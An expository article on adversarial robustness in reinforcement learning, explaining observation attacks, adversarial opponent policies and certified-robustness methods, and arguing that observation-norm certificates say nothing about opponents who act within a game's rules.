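# Why certificates against small observation changes do not cover opponents who act within the rules

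## Policies, opponents and small changes to observations

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment that returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Such networks can fail badly on inputs chosen to make them fail, and an attacker can supply those inputs in two quite different ways.

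In a game between two simulated humanoid robots, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to prevent it. At every moment the runner's policy receives a list of numbers, some of which give the positions of the blocker's joints. An attacker with access to that list can change the numbers slightly before they reach the policy, which makes the runner's information slightly false without changing the blocker's actual position. An attacker who controls the blocker can instead make it lie down. The runner's information is then accurate, but it describes a posture that ordinary blockers avoid. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained blockers that never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

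The runner in this example is the *victim*, the trained agent under attack, whose policy stays fixed. An *observation attacker* alters the victim's input directly without changing the true state of the world. An *opponent* is any other agent acting in the same environment, and an *adversarial policy* is an opponent's policy trained to make one particular victim fail, using only actions the environment allows. Such an opponent can give the victim only *natural observations*, which are truthful observations of states that allowed actions can reach, however unusual those states are.

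Outside the laboratory, opponents who act within the rules are often a more plausible threat than attackers who alter observations directly. Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear, as Gleave (2020) pointed out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. A trader's orders to an exchange appear in a rival's data feed, but the trader cannot rewrite other traders' orders. Certificates, the mathematical proofs of robustness that accompany some policies, concern attackers who alter observations directly.

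### States, observations and Markov games

The *state* is the full description of the environment at one moment. In the robot games, it includes the position and velocity of every joint of both bodies. The *observation* is whatever the policy receives, which may be much less. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the games and trained the robots that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. Each robot received only part of the state, consisting of its own joint angles, joint velocities and contact forces, and its opponent's relative position and joint angles.

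An *episode* is one run of the game, from the starting position until somebody wins or time runs out. The *return* is the total reward that an agent collects over the episode, usually with a discount on later rewards:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1. Bansal and colleagues used 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy, written $\pi$, maps each observation to either a single action or a probability for each possible action.

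When two agents share an environment, the standard model is the two-player *Markov game*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name of stochastic games. In the notation of Gleave and colleagues, with $\alpha$ for the opponent and $\nu$ for the victim, it has the form

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

$S$ is the set of states, and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the two players' sets of allowed actions. $T$ here is the joint transition function, not the last step. It takes the current state and both players' actions and gives a probability distribution over the next state. The two reward functions depend on the current state, both actions and the next state. In each step, both agents act, $T$ produces a new state, each agent collects its reward, and each policy receives an observation of the new state. An opponent's action can therefore affect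 the victim's input only by changing the state through $T$. The definition does not include an observation attacker, because that attacker tampers with the observation between the state and the policy.

If the victim's policy stays fixed, the game collapses into an ordinary one-player problem. The victim's behaviour becomes part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and the new transition function is

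$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker can now use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find an opponent with a high return. The attacker does not need to know the victim's weights, but must be able to play against it many times. Gleave and colleagues defended the assumption of a fixed victim by arguing that engineers in safety-critical work normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

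A game is *zero-sum* if the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may suffer when the other party behaves badly, so a bad result would not reveal a defect in the victim. The robot games were only loosely zero-sum. In the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues, the winner received 1,000 points and the loser minus 1,000, but both players received minus 1,000 for a draw.

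### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The study of observation attackers grew out of work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For an image $x$ and a change $r$, they minimised $\lVert r \rVert_2$, a measure of the change's size, while requiring that the classifier give the chosen label to $x + r$ and that every pixel value stay within its legal range. They found such changes for every image they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. They named the altered images *adversarial examples*.

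Two of their findings suggest that these were not chance glitches. First, random noise did far less harm than the tailored changes. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them barely readable, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Second, other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

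Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε does best to move every one of them by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. For 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, that is a shift of 10, although no single input moved by more than 0.01. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes how the network's training error $J$ responds to each input and moves every input by ε in the harmful direction:

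$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\eta$ is the change, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph. Researchers still study the phenomenon more than a decade later. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example.

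### Measuring a change

"Small" needs a yardstick, and the usual one is a norm, a function that turns a list of changes into a single size. The general formula, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out along with the balls built from it, is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose an observation consists of four numbers and an attacker changes them by $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$. The ℓ0 size is the count of numbers that changed, here 2. (ℓ0 is not a true norm, because the formula is undefined at $p = 0$.) The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change, here 0.4.

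An ℓp *ball* of radius ε around an input contains all inputs within ℓp distance ε of it. With a radius of 0.45, the change above stays inside the ℓ∞ ball but falls outside the ℓ2 ball, so a statement about robustness "up to 0.45" means little unless the norm is given. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used all three measures. They acknowledged that none is a perfect measure of what looks similar to a person, and that they chose these measures largely because most earlier work had used them.

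### From classifiers to policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. A policy that chooses among a few actions resembles a classifier whose labels are those actions. They assumed that the action a trained policy favours is the correct label, and used the fast gradient sign method to push the policy away from it. They attacked policies they had trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders).

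Each observation consisted of the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. In many cases an ℓ∞ change of only 0.001 cut the average score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the picture erases a change this small. An attacker must therefore make the change after the image has been converted to more precise numbers and before the network receives them. Each score was an average over only ten plays, but the drop appeared in all four games and with all three training algorithms. Changes computed on one policy also lowered the scores of other policies trained for the same game, though by less.

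The form of the attack depended on the choice of norm. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the ℓ1 size, the sum of all the individual changes, with the same total budget. At an ε of 0.001 that budget is about 28, enough to switch 28 of the 28,224 numbers from black to white. In Pong, the best use of this budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point.

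The attack changed only what the policy observed, and left the real ball and the rest of the game's state as they were. Most research on attacks against policies in the following years kept this set-up, as Gleave and colleagues noted when they proposed to study opponents.

### Self-play

There was a reason to worry less about opponents, at least in competitive games, because developers commonly train agents for these games by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against current or past copies of itself. Bansal and colleagues called this a perfect curriculum, because an opponent of equal skill is never too easy or too hard. In games with unequal roles, such as a penalty shoot-out, a kicker and a goalkeeper with separate policies train against each other. But when Bansal and colleagues matched each agent with the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other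 never recovered, so they drew opponents at random from older versions instead.

An agent trained through self-play meets an adversary in every episode, so one might expect it to encounter any easy trick in training and learn to counter it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) compared this hope with adversarial training for image classifiers, which gain some robustness when developers add adversarial examples to the training data. Theory also seemed to support the hope. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy gets at least the value of the game on average, against any opponent. In practice, AlphaGo had beaten world champions at Go, and OpenAI Five had beaten a professional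 team at the video game Dota 2.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail to remove a policy's weaknesses. An agent that always plays rock loses to one that has learned paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Training only against the latest opponent can cycle through these three strategies forever. Training against the average of all past opponents leads towards playing each hand a third of the time, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Practical self-play with neural networks falls between these two methods and is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. Game theorists call the remaining weakness *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a policy beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Wang and colleagues also report a more hopeful argument, from Czarnecki and others, that such cycles become rarer in real games like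 Go as the players become more skilled. If so, a superhuman program should have few of these weaknesses left.

### The rules of Go

Go is a good place to test that view, and readers need only a few rules to follow the tests. Tromp's *The game of Go* gives a version of the rules that he developed with Bill Taylor and that many Go programs use. Black and White take turns on an empty grid of 19 by 19 points, and Black goes first. At each turn, a player either passes or places a stone of their own colour on an empty point, and stones never move once placed.

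Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*; a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. A player who fills a group's last liberty *captures* it and removes all its stones, so even a group of fifty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left. If a move captures nothing and leaves the player's own group without liberties, that group is removed instead. No move may recreate an earlier whole-board position.

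The game ends when both players pass in succession. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points connected, directly or through other empty points, only to their stones. White receives extra points to make up for Black moving first, 6.5 in the matches of Wang and colleagues.

The scoring rule differs from human practice in how it treats dead stones. Suppose Black has walled off a large corner and a single White stone inside it cannot survive. Two people would agree that the stone is dead, remove it and give the corner to Black. Under the plain Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty points around the stone connect to both colours and count for neither player unless Black captures the stone before the game ends. Wang and colleagues used an amended version that automatically removes such stones if they lie inside groups the other side could not capture even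 with unlimited moves in a row. The plain rule applied everywhere else, so a player who passed too soon could lose a game that any human referee would have scored as a win.

Both players in Go can see the whole position, and a Go program's network receives the true position and the recent moves as input. An opponent can change that input only by placing a stone or passing.

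## What an observation-norm certificate proves

An *observation-norm certificate* is a proof about a policy's behaviour that holds for every observation change inside a stated ℓp ball, including changes that nobody has tried. Attacks like those on the Atari policies can show that a policy is fragile, but a failed attack proves little, because a better one may still succeed. The certificate's usefulness depends on the attacker model that the proof assumes.

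### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They took an ordinary one-player decision process and added a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing everything that an observation attacker may show the policy in place of $s$. One step then runs as follows:

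$$\hat{s}_t \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The attacker picks the observation $\hat{s}_t$, the policy chooses an action based on it, and the environment moves on from the true state $s_t$ by its usual transition function $P$. In their example, a car with a faulty GPS reading may steer into a wall because it has the wrong position, but the wall has not moved. In their experiments, the set of allowed observations $B(s)$ was an ℓ∞ ball around the true state.

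The same paper gives a toy example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker may show the policy any state in place of any other. With a discount of 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a return of 100 without an attacker. Under attack its return falls to 0, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin gets 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores its observations. Robustness of this kind means reacting less to observations, which lowers the return when there is no attacker.

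Zhang and colleagues also proved a general limit on the damage. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ without an attacker and $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ the expected return under the worst attacker. Then

$$\max_s \left[ V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s) \right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \; \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

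$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step, and $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D_{TV}$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by at most about half a percentage point. The bound is therefore a weak guarantee, and its main use was to justify a training method that penalises a policy for changing its action distribution within $B(s)$.

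### Certificates for a single step

A *per-step certificate* proves that the policy chooses the same action at one state for every observation in the ball. Many policies with a short list of actions score each action, usually by estimating the return that follows it, and take the one with the highest score. For these policies, the certificate has to show that the same action scores highest throughout the ball.

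One method propagates bounds through the network. Suppose the ball lets one input vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the first layer computes twice the first input minus the second. Its value then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The same calculation for every unit gives ranges for the whole layer, which serve as inputs to the next layer, and so on to the output. At the output, the method gives an upper bound on each other action's score minus the leading action's score. If all these bounds are below zero, no change in the ball can alter the action.

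The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation lets every unit take its extreme value at once, even when no single input could produce that combination. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter variant, which encloses each nonlinear unit between straight lines and takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally. They tested it on four Atari games with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Over 50 episodes, the certificate held for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. It did not hold for any of the actions taken by ordinary agents.

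A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. The RoadRunner agent averaged 44,638 points without an attacker and 44,678 under the longest attack tested, although more than half of its actions had no certificate. A Pong agent trained against simulated attacks, without using the bounds, also kept its perfect score under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate.

Another way is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy network that is *1-Lipschitz* in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no score can change by more than the observation does. An observation change of size ε can lower the highest score by at most ε and raise the second-highest by at most ε, so the certified radius is at least half the gap between them. With scores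 of 0.62 and 0.50, the radius is at least 0.06.

None of this applies directly to robots like the runner and the blocker, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces. Almost any change in the observation changes such an action slightly, so Zhang and colleagues could certify only an upper limit on how far it moves.

### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to the network's weights, and its bounds get looser as networks grow. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers, only requires running the network many times. The smoothed policy makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that the network outputs most often. The certificate applies to this smoothed policy, not to the network inside it.

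Let $p$ be the probability that the network chooses the leading action under noise. An attacker who shifts the observation by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If $\delta$ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, which limits how much the network's choices can change. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates the inputs that lead to the favoured action from all others, and the probability falls from $p$ to

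$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The action keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If σ = 0.10 and the network chooses the same action in 90% of noisy copies, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.128. At 99%, the radius is 0.233.

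Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted the method to policies that score their actions. Scores are not probabilities, so they averaged each score over the noise and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}_1 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}_2 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

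Here $\tilde{Q}_1$ and $\tilde{Q}_2$ are the averaged scores of the best and second-best actions. The range of a trained network's scores is not known in advance, so it was estimated from a large set of states, and any score outside it was cut off. More noise can enlarge or shrink the radius, because it makes the averaged scores change more slowly but also brings them closer together. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during play.

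### From single steps to the whole episode

A *return certificate* proves that the total reward over an episode stays above a stated value. Per-step certificates sometimes imply one, because if the action stays the same at every step, the states and rewards also stay the same, and so does the return. Zhang and colleagues obtained this result for Pong, but only for the starting conditions in their test episodes, since they could not check every possible start.

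The argument fails when some steps lack a certificate. At those steps, the attacker might cause a different action, which leads to a different state, and certifying the return requires following each branch to its end. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps produce about a million branches. Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return out of reach for most tasks.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the branches by certifying the return directly. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode:

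$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker can distribute the total allowed observation change across an episode however they like, for instance by leaving a Pong agent's observations unchanged until the ball nears its paddle. The certificate still holds even if the attack changes the agent's individual actions.

Proving this is harder than for a classifier because the attacker can adapt during the episode. Smoothing certificates for classifiers rest on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The lemma identifies the worst possible classifier for the defender, which gives the right answer on exactly the noise patterns that the attack makes relatively rare. The usual calculation assumes that the attack only moves the centre of the Gaussian noise. During an episode, however, the attacker can see the earlier noise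 and respond to it. For example, an attacker might alter the second observation only if the first noise value was positive. The distribution of the combined disturbance over the two steps then consists of halves of two Gaussians with different centres, so the usual formula no longer applies.

Kumar and colleagues therefore proved an adaptive version of the lemma. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then showed that, in the worst case over all environments and policies, no adaptive attacker does better than one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. That attacker merely moves the centre of a Gaussian, so the familiar formula returns. If the smoothed policy reaches a given return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget it reaches that return with probability at least

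$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

A policy that wins 95% of its games without an attacker is therefore guaranteed to win at least 74% if $B = \sigma$, but only 36% if $B = 2\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues constructed an environment and a policy that attain this bound, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions. For games with graded scores, they applied the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combined the results into a lower bound on the mean return.

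Kumar and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 10,000 episodes per task, at 95% confidence. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), 250 steps of Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends when either side scores. The method succeeded in Pong and Cartpole, where the smoothed agent's certified minimum score was higher than the score an undefended agent actually achieved under attack. The smoothed agents also resisted the attacks much better than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks weak.

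A round of Pong lasts around 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game. Spreading the same budget over a longer game also leaves less for each observation. An attacker who spreads it evenly can change each of 100 observations by $B/10$, but each of 10,000 observations by only $B/100$.

### Other return certificates

CROP measures the attack differently, with a separate limit of ε on the ℓ2 change at every step. Its *global smoothing* treats the return as a function of the whole sequence of observation changes and averages it over random noise. The averaged return cannot change faster than a known rate, so over $H$ steps an attacker can lower its mean by at most

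$$\frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \varepsilon \sqrt{H}$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.10, that is 80% of the whole range of returns. The same attack uses a Policy Smoothing budget of exactly $B = \sigma$, which cost the 95% winner above only 21 percentage points. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the mean bound could be loose and added a tighter one for percentiles of the return, such as the median.

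CROP's *local smoothing* smooths each state separately, works out which actions an attacker could cause there, and searches the resulting branches of play for the lowest return. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, objected that CROP handles only attackers who do not adapt to what they have seen. This objection is fair for the global bound but weaker for the local search, which allows for every permitted change at each step, however the attacker chose it.

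ReCePS also begins with a sample of noisy episodes, but treats an attack as a change in how often each kind of episode occurs. An attacker wants to make bad episodes more common, but the size limit on the observation changes restricts how far the frequencies can shift. Mu and colleagues measured this shift with an *f-divergence*, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. One example is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals $B^2/2\sigma^2$ when an attack moves the centre of Gaussian noise by $B$. The lowest mean return that any permitted shift could produce is then the solution to a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably.

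Mu and colleagues reported that their method, ReCePS, gives tighter ℓ2 bounds than earlier methods. In games that end simply in a win or a loss, Policy Smoothing's formula is already the best possible, so any improvement can come only from estimating the probabilities better. The clearer gain is that ReCePS also covers ℓ1 limits on observation changes and ℓ0 limits on action changes, where an attacker overrides the victim's chosen action at a limited number of steps.

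### Training for larger certificates

The methods so far mostly certify whatever policy they are given, and the results can be disappointing. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a policy is trained simply by adding noise to the observations, its certified return drops quickly to zero as the attacker's budget grows, and even a small certified budget comes with a much lower return than the agent could get without noise.

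CAMP makes the certified radius part of the training objective. To do this, its authors turned the Policy Smoothing bound around and asked how large a budget a policy can withstand while keeping a target mean return $\xi$. If $r_1$ is the lowest return among the sampled episodes and $p_1$ is a lower bound on the probability of earning at least $r_1$, the budget is

$$\tau = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\xi / r_1)\right]$$

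For example, with $r_1 = 100$, $p_1 = 0.98$, a target of 60 and σ = 0.2, the policy withstands a total ℓ2 budget of about 0.36. A training algorithm cannot directly increase $\tau$, because $p_1$ comes from counting episodes and has no usable gradient. CAMP instead increases the certified radius at individual steps. To keep training stable, the main network imitates the choices of a second network that learns the task in the ordinary way. In tasks with discrete actions, Wang, Moore and colleagues reported certified mean returns up to twice those of earlier training methods.

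*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) extended certified training to a setting with several agents. Four simulated robots had to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid without colliding. Each robot observed only the 5 by 5 window of cells around it, encoded as 75 numbers that marked obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. With noise of σ = 0.10, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.088 for ordinary training and 0.141 for Ahmed's best method, which rewards large radii during training. A variant that added the smoothing after training reached 0.207. The maximum possible in this test was about 0.22, because Ahmed estimated each radius at 99.9% confidence from only 500 noisy copies of the observation.

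The variant with the largest radius was also the worst to deploy. It reached 57.5% of its goals on unaltered observations and 0.8% under the most damaging attack, compared with 95.0% and 77.5% for the best method. The certificates held only for the smoothed versions of the policies. Ahmed deployed the unsmoothed versions because smoothing reduced every policy's success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore presented the radii as a check on training, not as a guarantee for the deployed robots. The attack results also need some caution, because the ten-step attack was probably far from the worst case. Ahmed reports that it left the ordinary policy's success at 72.5%, even with five restarts, while a one-step attack with the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.20 cut it to 2.5%. A more thorough search should normally do at least as much harm.

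### Other agents inside the fixed environment

Several of these tasks contain other agents. Pong has an opposing paddle controlled by the game's program, CROP's driving task has other cars, and Ahmed's robots operate alongside one another. In every certificate, the victim's policy and the environment's transition function stay fixed, and the other agents' behaviour is part of the environment.

| Certificate | What may vary | What stays fixed | Other agents |
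|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, per-step | One observation, within an ℓ∞ ball | The true state at that step | Part of the true state |
| Nie and colleagues, per-step | One observation, within an ℓ∞ ball | The true state at that step | Part of the true state |
| Wu and colleagues, per-step and return | Each observation, by at most ε in ℓ2 | Transition function and distribution of starting states | Inside the transition function |
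| Kumar and colleagues, return | All observations, within one ℓ2 budget | The rules by which the game produces each new state | Inside those rules |
| Mu and colleagues, return | Observations in ℓ1 or ℓ2, or the victim's own actions in ℓ0 | Transition function | Inside the transition function |
| Wang, Moore and colleagues, return | All observations, within one ℓ2 budget | Transition function | Inside the transition function |
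| Ahmed, per-step | One robot's view, within an ℓ2 ball | The grid, the goals and the true positions at that step | Teammates with the same policy |

The Policy Smoothing theorem allows the environment to depend on the entire history of play, so it can include an opponent who watches the victim and responds cleverly. However, the opponent must use the same strategy in the sampled episodes and in the episodes that the guarantee covers. An opponent who switches to a new strategy creates a different environment, with a different and unknown $p$.

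The researchers who built these methods knew of the distinction. Zhang and colleagues contrasted their model with the two-player Markov game, in which an opponent's action can change the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) placed the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues in the two-player framework for the same reason, and Ahmed called those policies a different threat model. Kumar and colleagues mentioned both kinds of attack in their introduction, certified against altered observations, and left multi-agent settings to future work.

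## Why the certified statement leaves the opponent out

A return certificate and a guarantee of safety against opponents can both say "the victim's return never falls below $c$", but they differ in what is allowed to vary.

Let $J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, \delta)$ be the victim's expected return when the victim follows policy $\pi_\nu$, the opponent follows policy $\pi_\alpha$, and an observation attacker changes the victim's inputs by $\delta$. Here $\delta$ stands for the whole sequence of changes during an episode, and $\delta = 0$ means that every observation is truthful. A return certificate has the form

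$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha^0, \delta) \ge c$$

where $\pi_\alpha^0$ is the one opponent that was present when the researchers computed the certificate. Safety against opponents who act within the rules requires

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha \in \Pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0) \ge c$$

where $\Pi_\alpha$ contains every policy that uses only allowed actions.

| | Truthful observations | Observations altered by up to ε |
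|---|---|---|
| The certified opponent | Both inequalities apply | Only the return certificate applies |
| Any other opponent | Only safety against legal play applies | Neither applies |

The two inequalities overlap in only one case, where the opponent is the certified one and the observations are truthful. A developer who proved both would still have no guarantee against a new opponent who works together with an observation attacker.

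*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) studies both observation attackers and opponents who act within the rules. It sets a norm limit on the vector that an observation attacker adds to the victim's input, but only the rules of the game limit the states that an opponent can create.

Newer certificates have changed the measure of success but not what varies. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replaced the mean return with a measure that penalises erratic results:

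$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

With β = −0.1, a policy whose returns have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100 scores about 45. The certificate is still a minimum over observation changes with total ℓp size at most ε, and the next state still comes from one fixed transition function.

The minimum over opponents is a familiar object elsewhere in the field. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a "protagonist" alongside an adversary that acts in the same environment. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) writes the goal as

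$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$$

This is a training objective, and training does not prove that the inner minimum is high. If a trained adversary holds the victim to a return of 20, the minimum is at most 20, but a better adversary might push the return lower. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged the same limit on their own attack, which can show that a victim is weak but not that it is strong.

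### One opponent, one environment

Certificates treat the opponent as part of the transition function. Fixing the victim's policy gave the attacker a one-player problem, and the same reduction works in the other direction. If the opponent keeps to a policy $\pi_\alpha$, the victim faces a one-player process with the transition function

$$P_{\pi_\alpha}(s' \mid s, a_\nu) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

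This is an average of the game's joint transition function $T$ over the opponent's possible actions. The victim's reward can depend on the opponent in the same way.

Suppose a runner who takes a step stays upright with probability 0.9 if the blocker stands still and 0.4 if the blocker pushes. The runner then stays upright with probability 0.85 against a blocker that pushes a tenth of the time, and 0.4 against one that always pushes. The rules, the runner and the runner's action are the same in both cases, but the one-player process is different.

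The fixed transition function in a return certificate is $P_{\pi_\alpha^0}$, the one for the certified opponent. A new opponent gives the victim a new process, which requires a new certificate. For the victim that wins 95% of its games against the certified opponent, the bound of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a 74% win rate under attack. If that victim wins only 30% of its games against a new opponent, its win rate is far below the guarantee even when its observations are unchanged. The theorem remains correct, but its input is now 0.30 instead of 0.95.

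The risk-averse measure $U_\beta$ provides a limited exception. Li and colleagues mention that it has an interpretation as a way of guarding against errors in the model of the environment. A standard identity makes this precise. Let $q_0$ be the probability distribution of whole episodes against the certified opponent and $q_1$ the distribution against a new one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[R] \ge U_\beta(q_0) - \frac{1}{|\beta|} D_{KL}(q_1 \,\Vert\, q_0)$$

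where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With β = −0.1, a new opponent who changes the distribution of episodes by a divergence of 0.5 can lower the mean return to at most 5 points below the certified value of $U_\beta$. A small change in an opponent's habits therefore has a bounded cost.

The protection disappears when the new opponent produces episodes that could never happen against the old one, because the divergence is then infinite. This restriction is severe if the certified opponent is a deterministic program. Such a program always makes the same move in a given situation, so an opponent who makes a different move usually creates an episode that has zero probability under $q_0$. Adversarial policies also tend to succeed through behaviour that ordinary opponents never show.

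### How the two kinds of certificate fail

A per-step certificate is a statement about the network near one observation, with no reference to an opponent or a return. It therefore remains true whoever produced that observation. A developer can even compute a new certificate during an attack, at the state where the victim is about to lose.

The certificate's condition, which Wu and colleagues write as $\pi(s + \delta) = \pi(s)$, compares the policy's action only with the action the same policy would take on the true observation. If that action is a blunder, the certificate guarantees that the policy will make the same blunder under small observation changes. Researchers can certify an image classifier's accuracy by also checking its stable answer against a human-assigned label, but game states usually have no such label.

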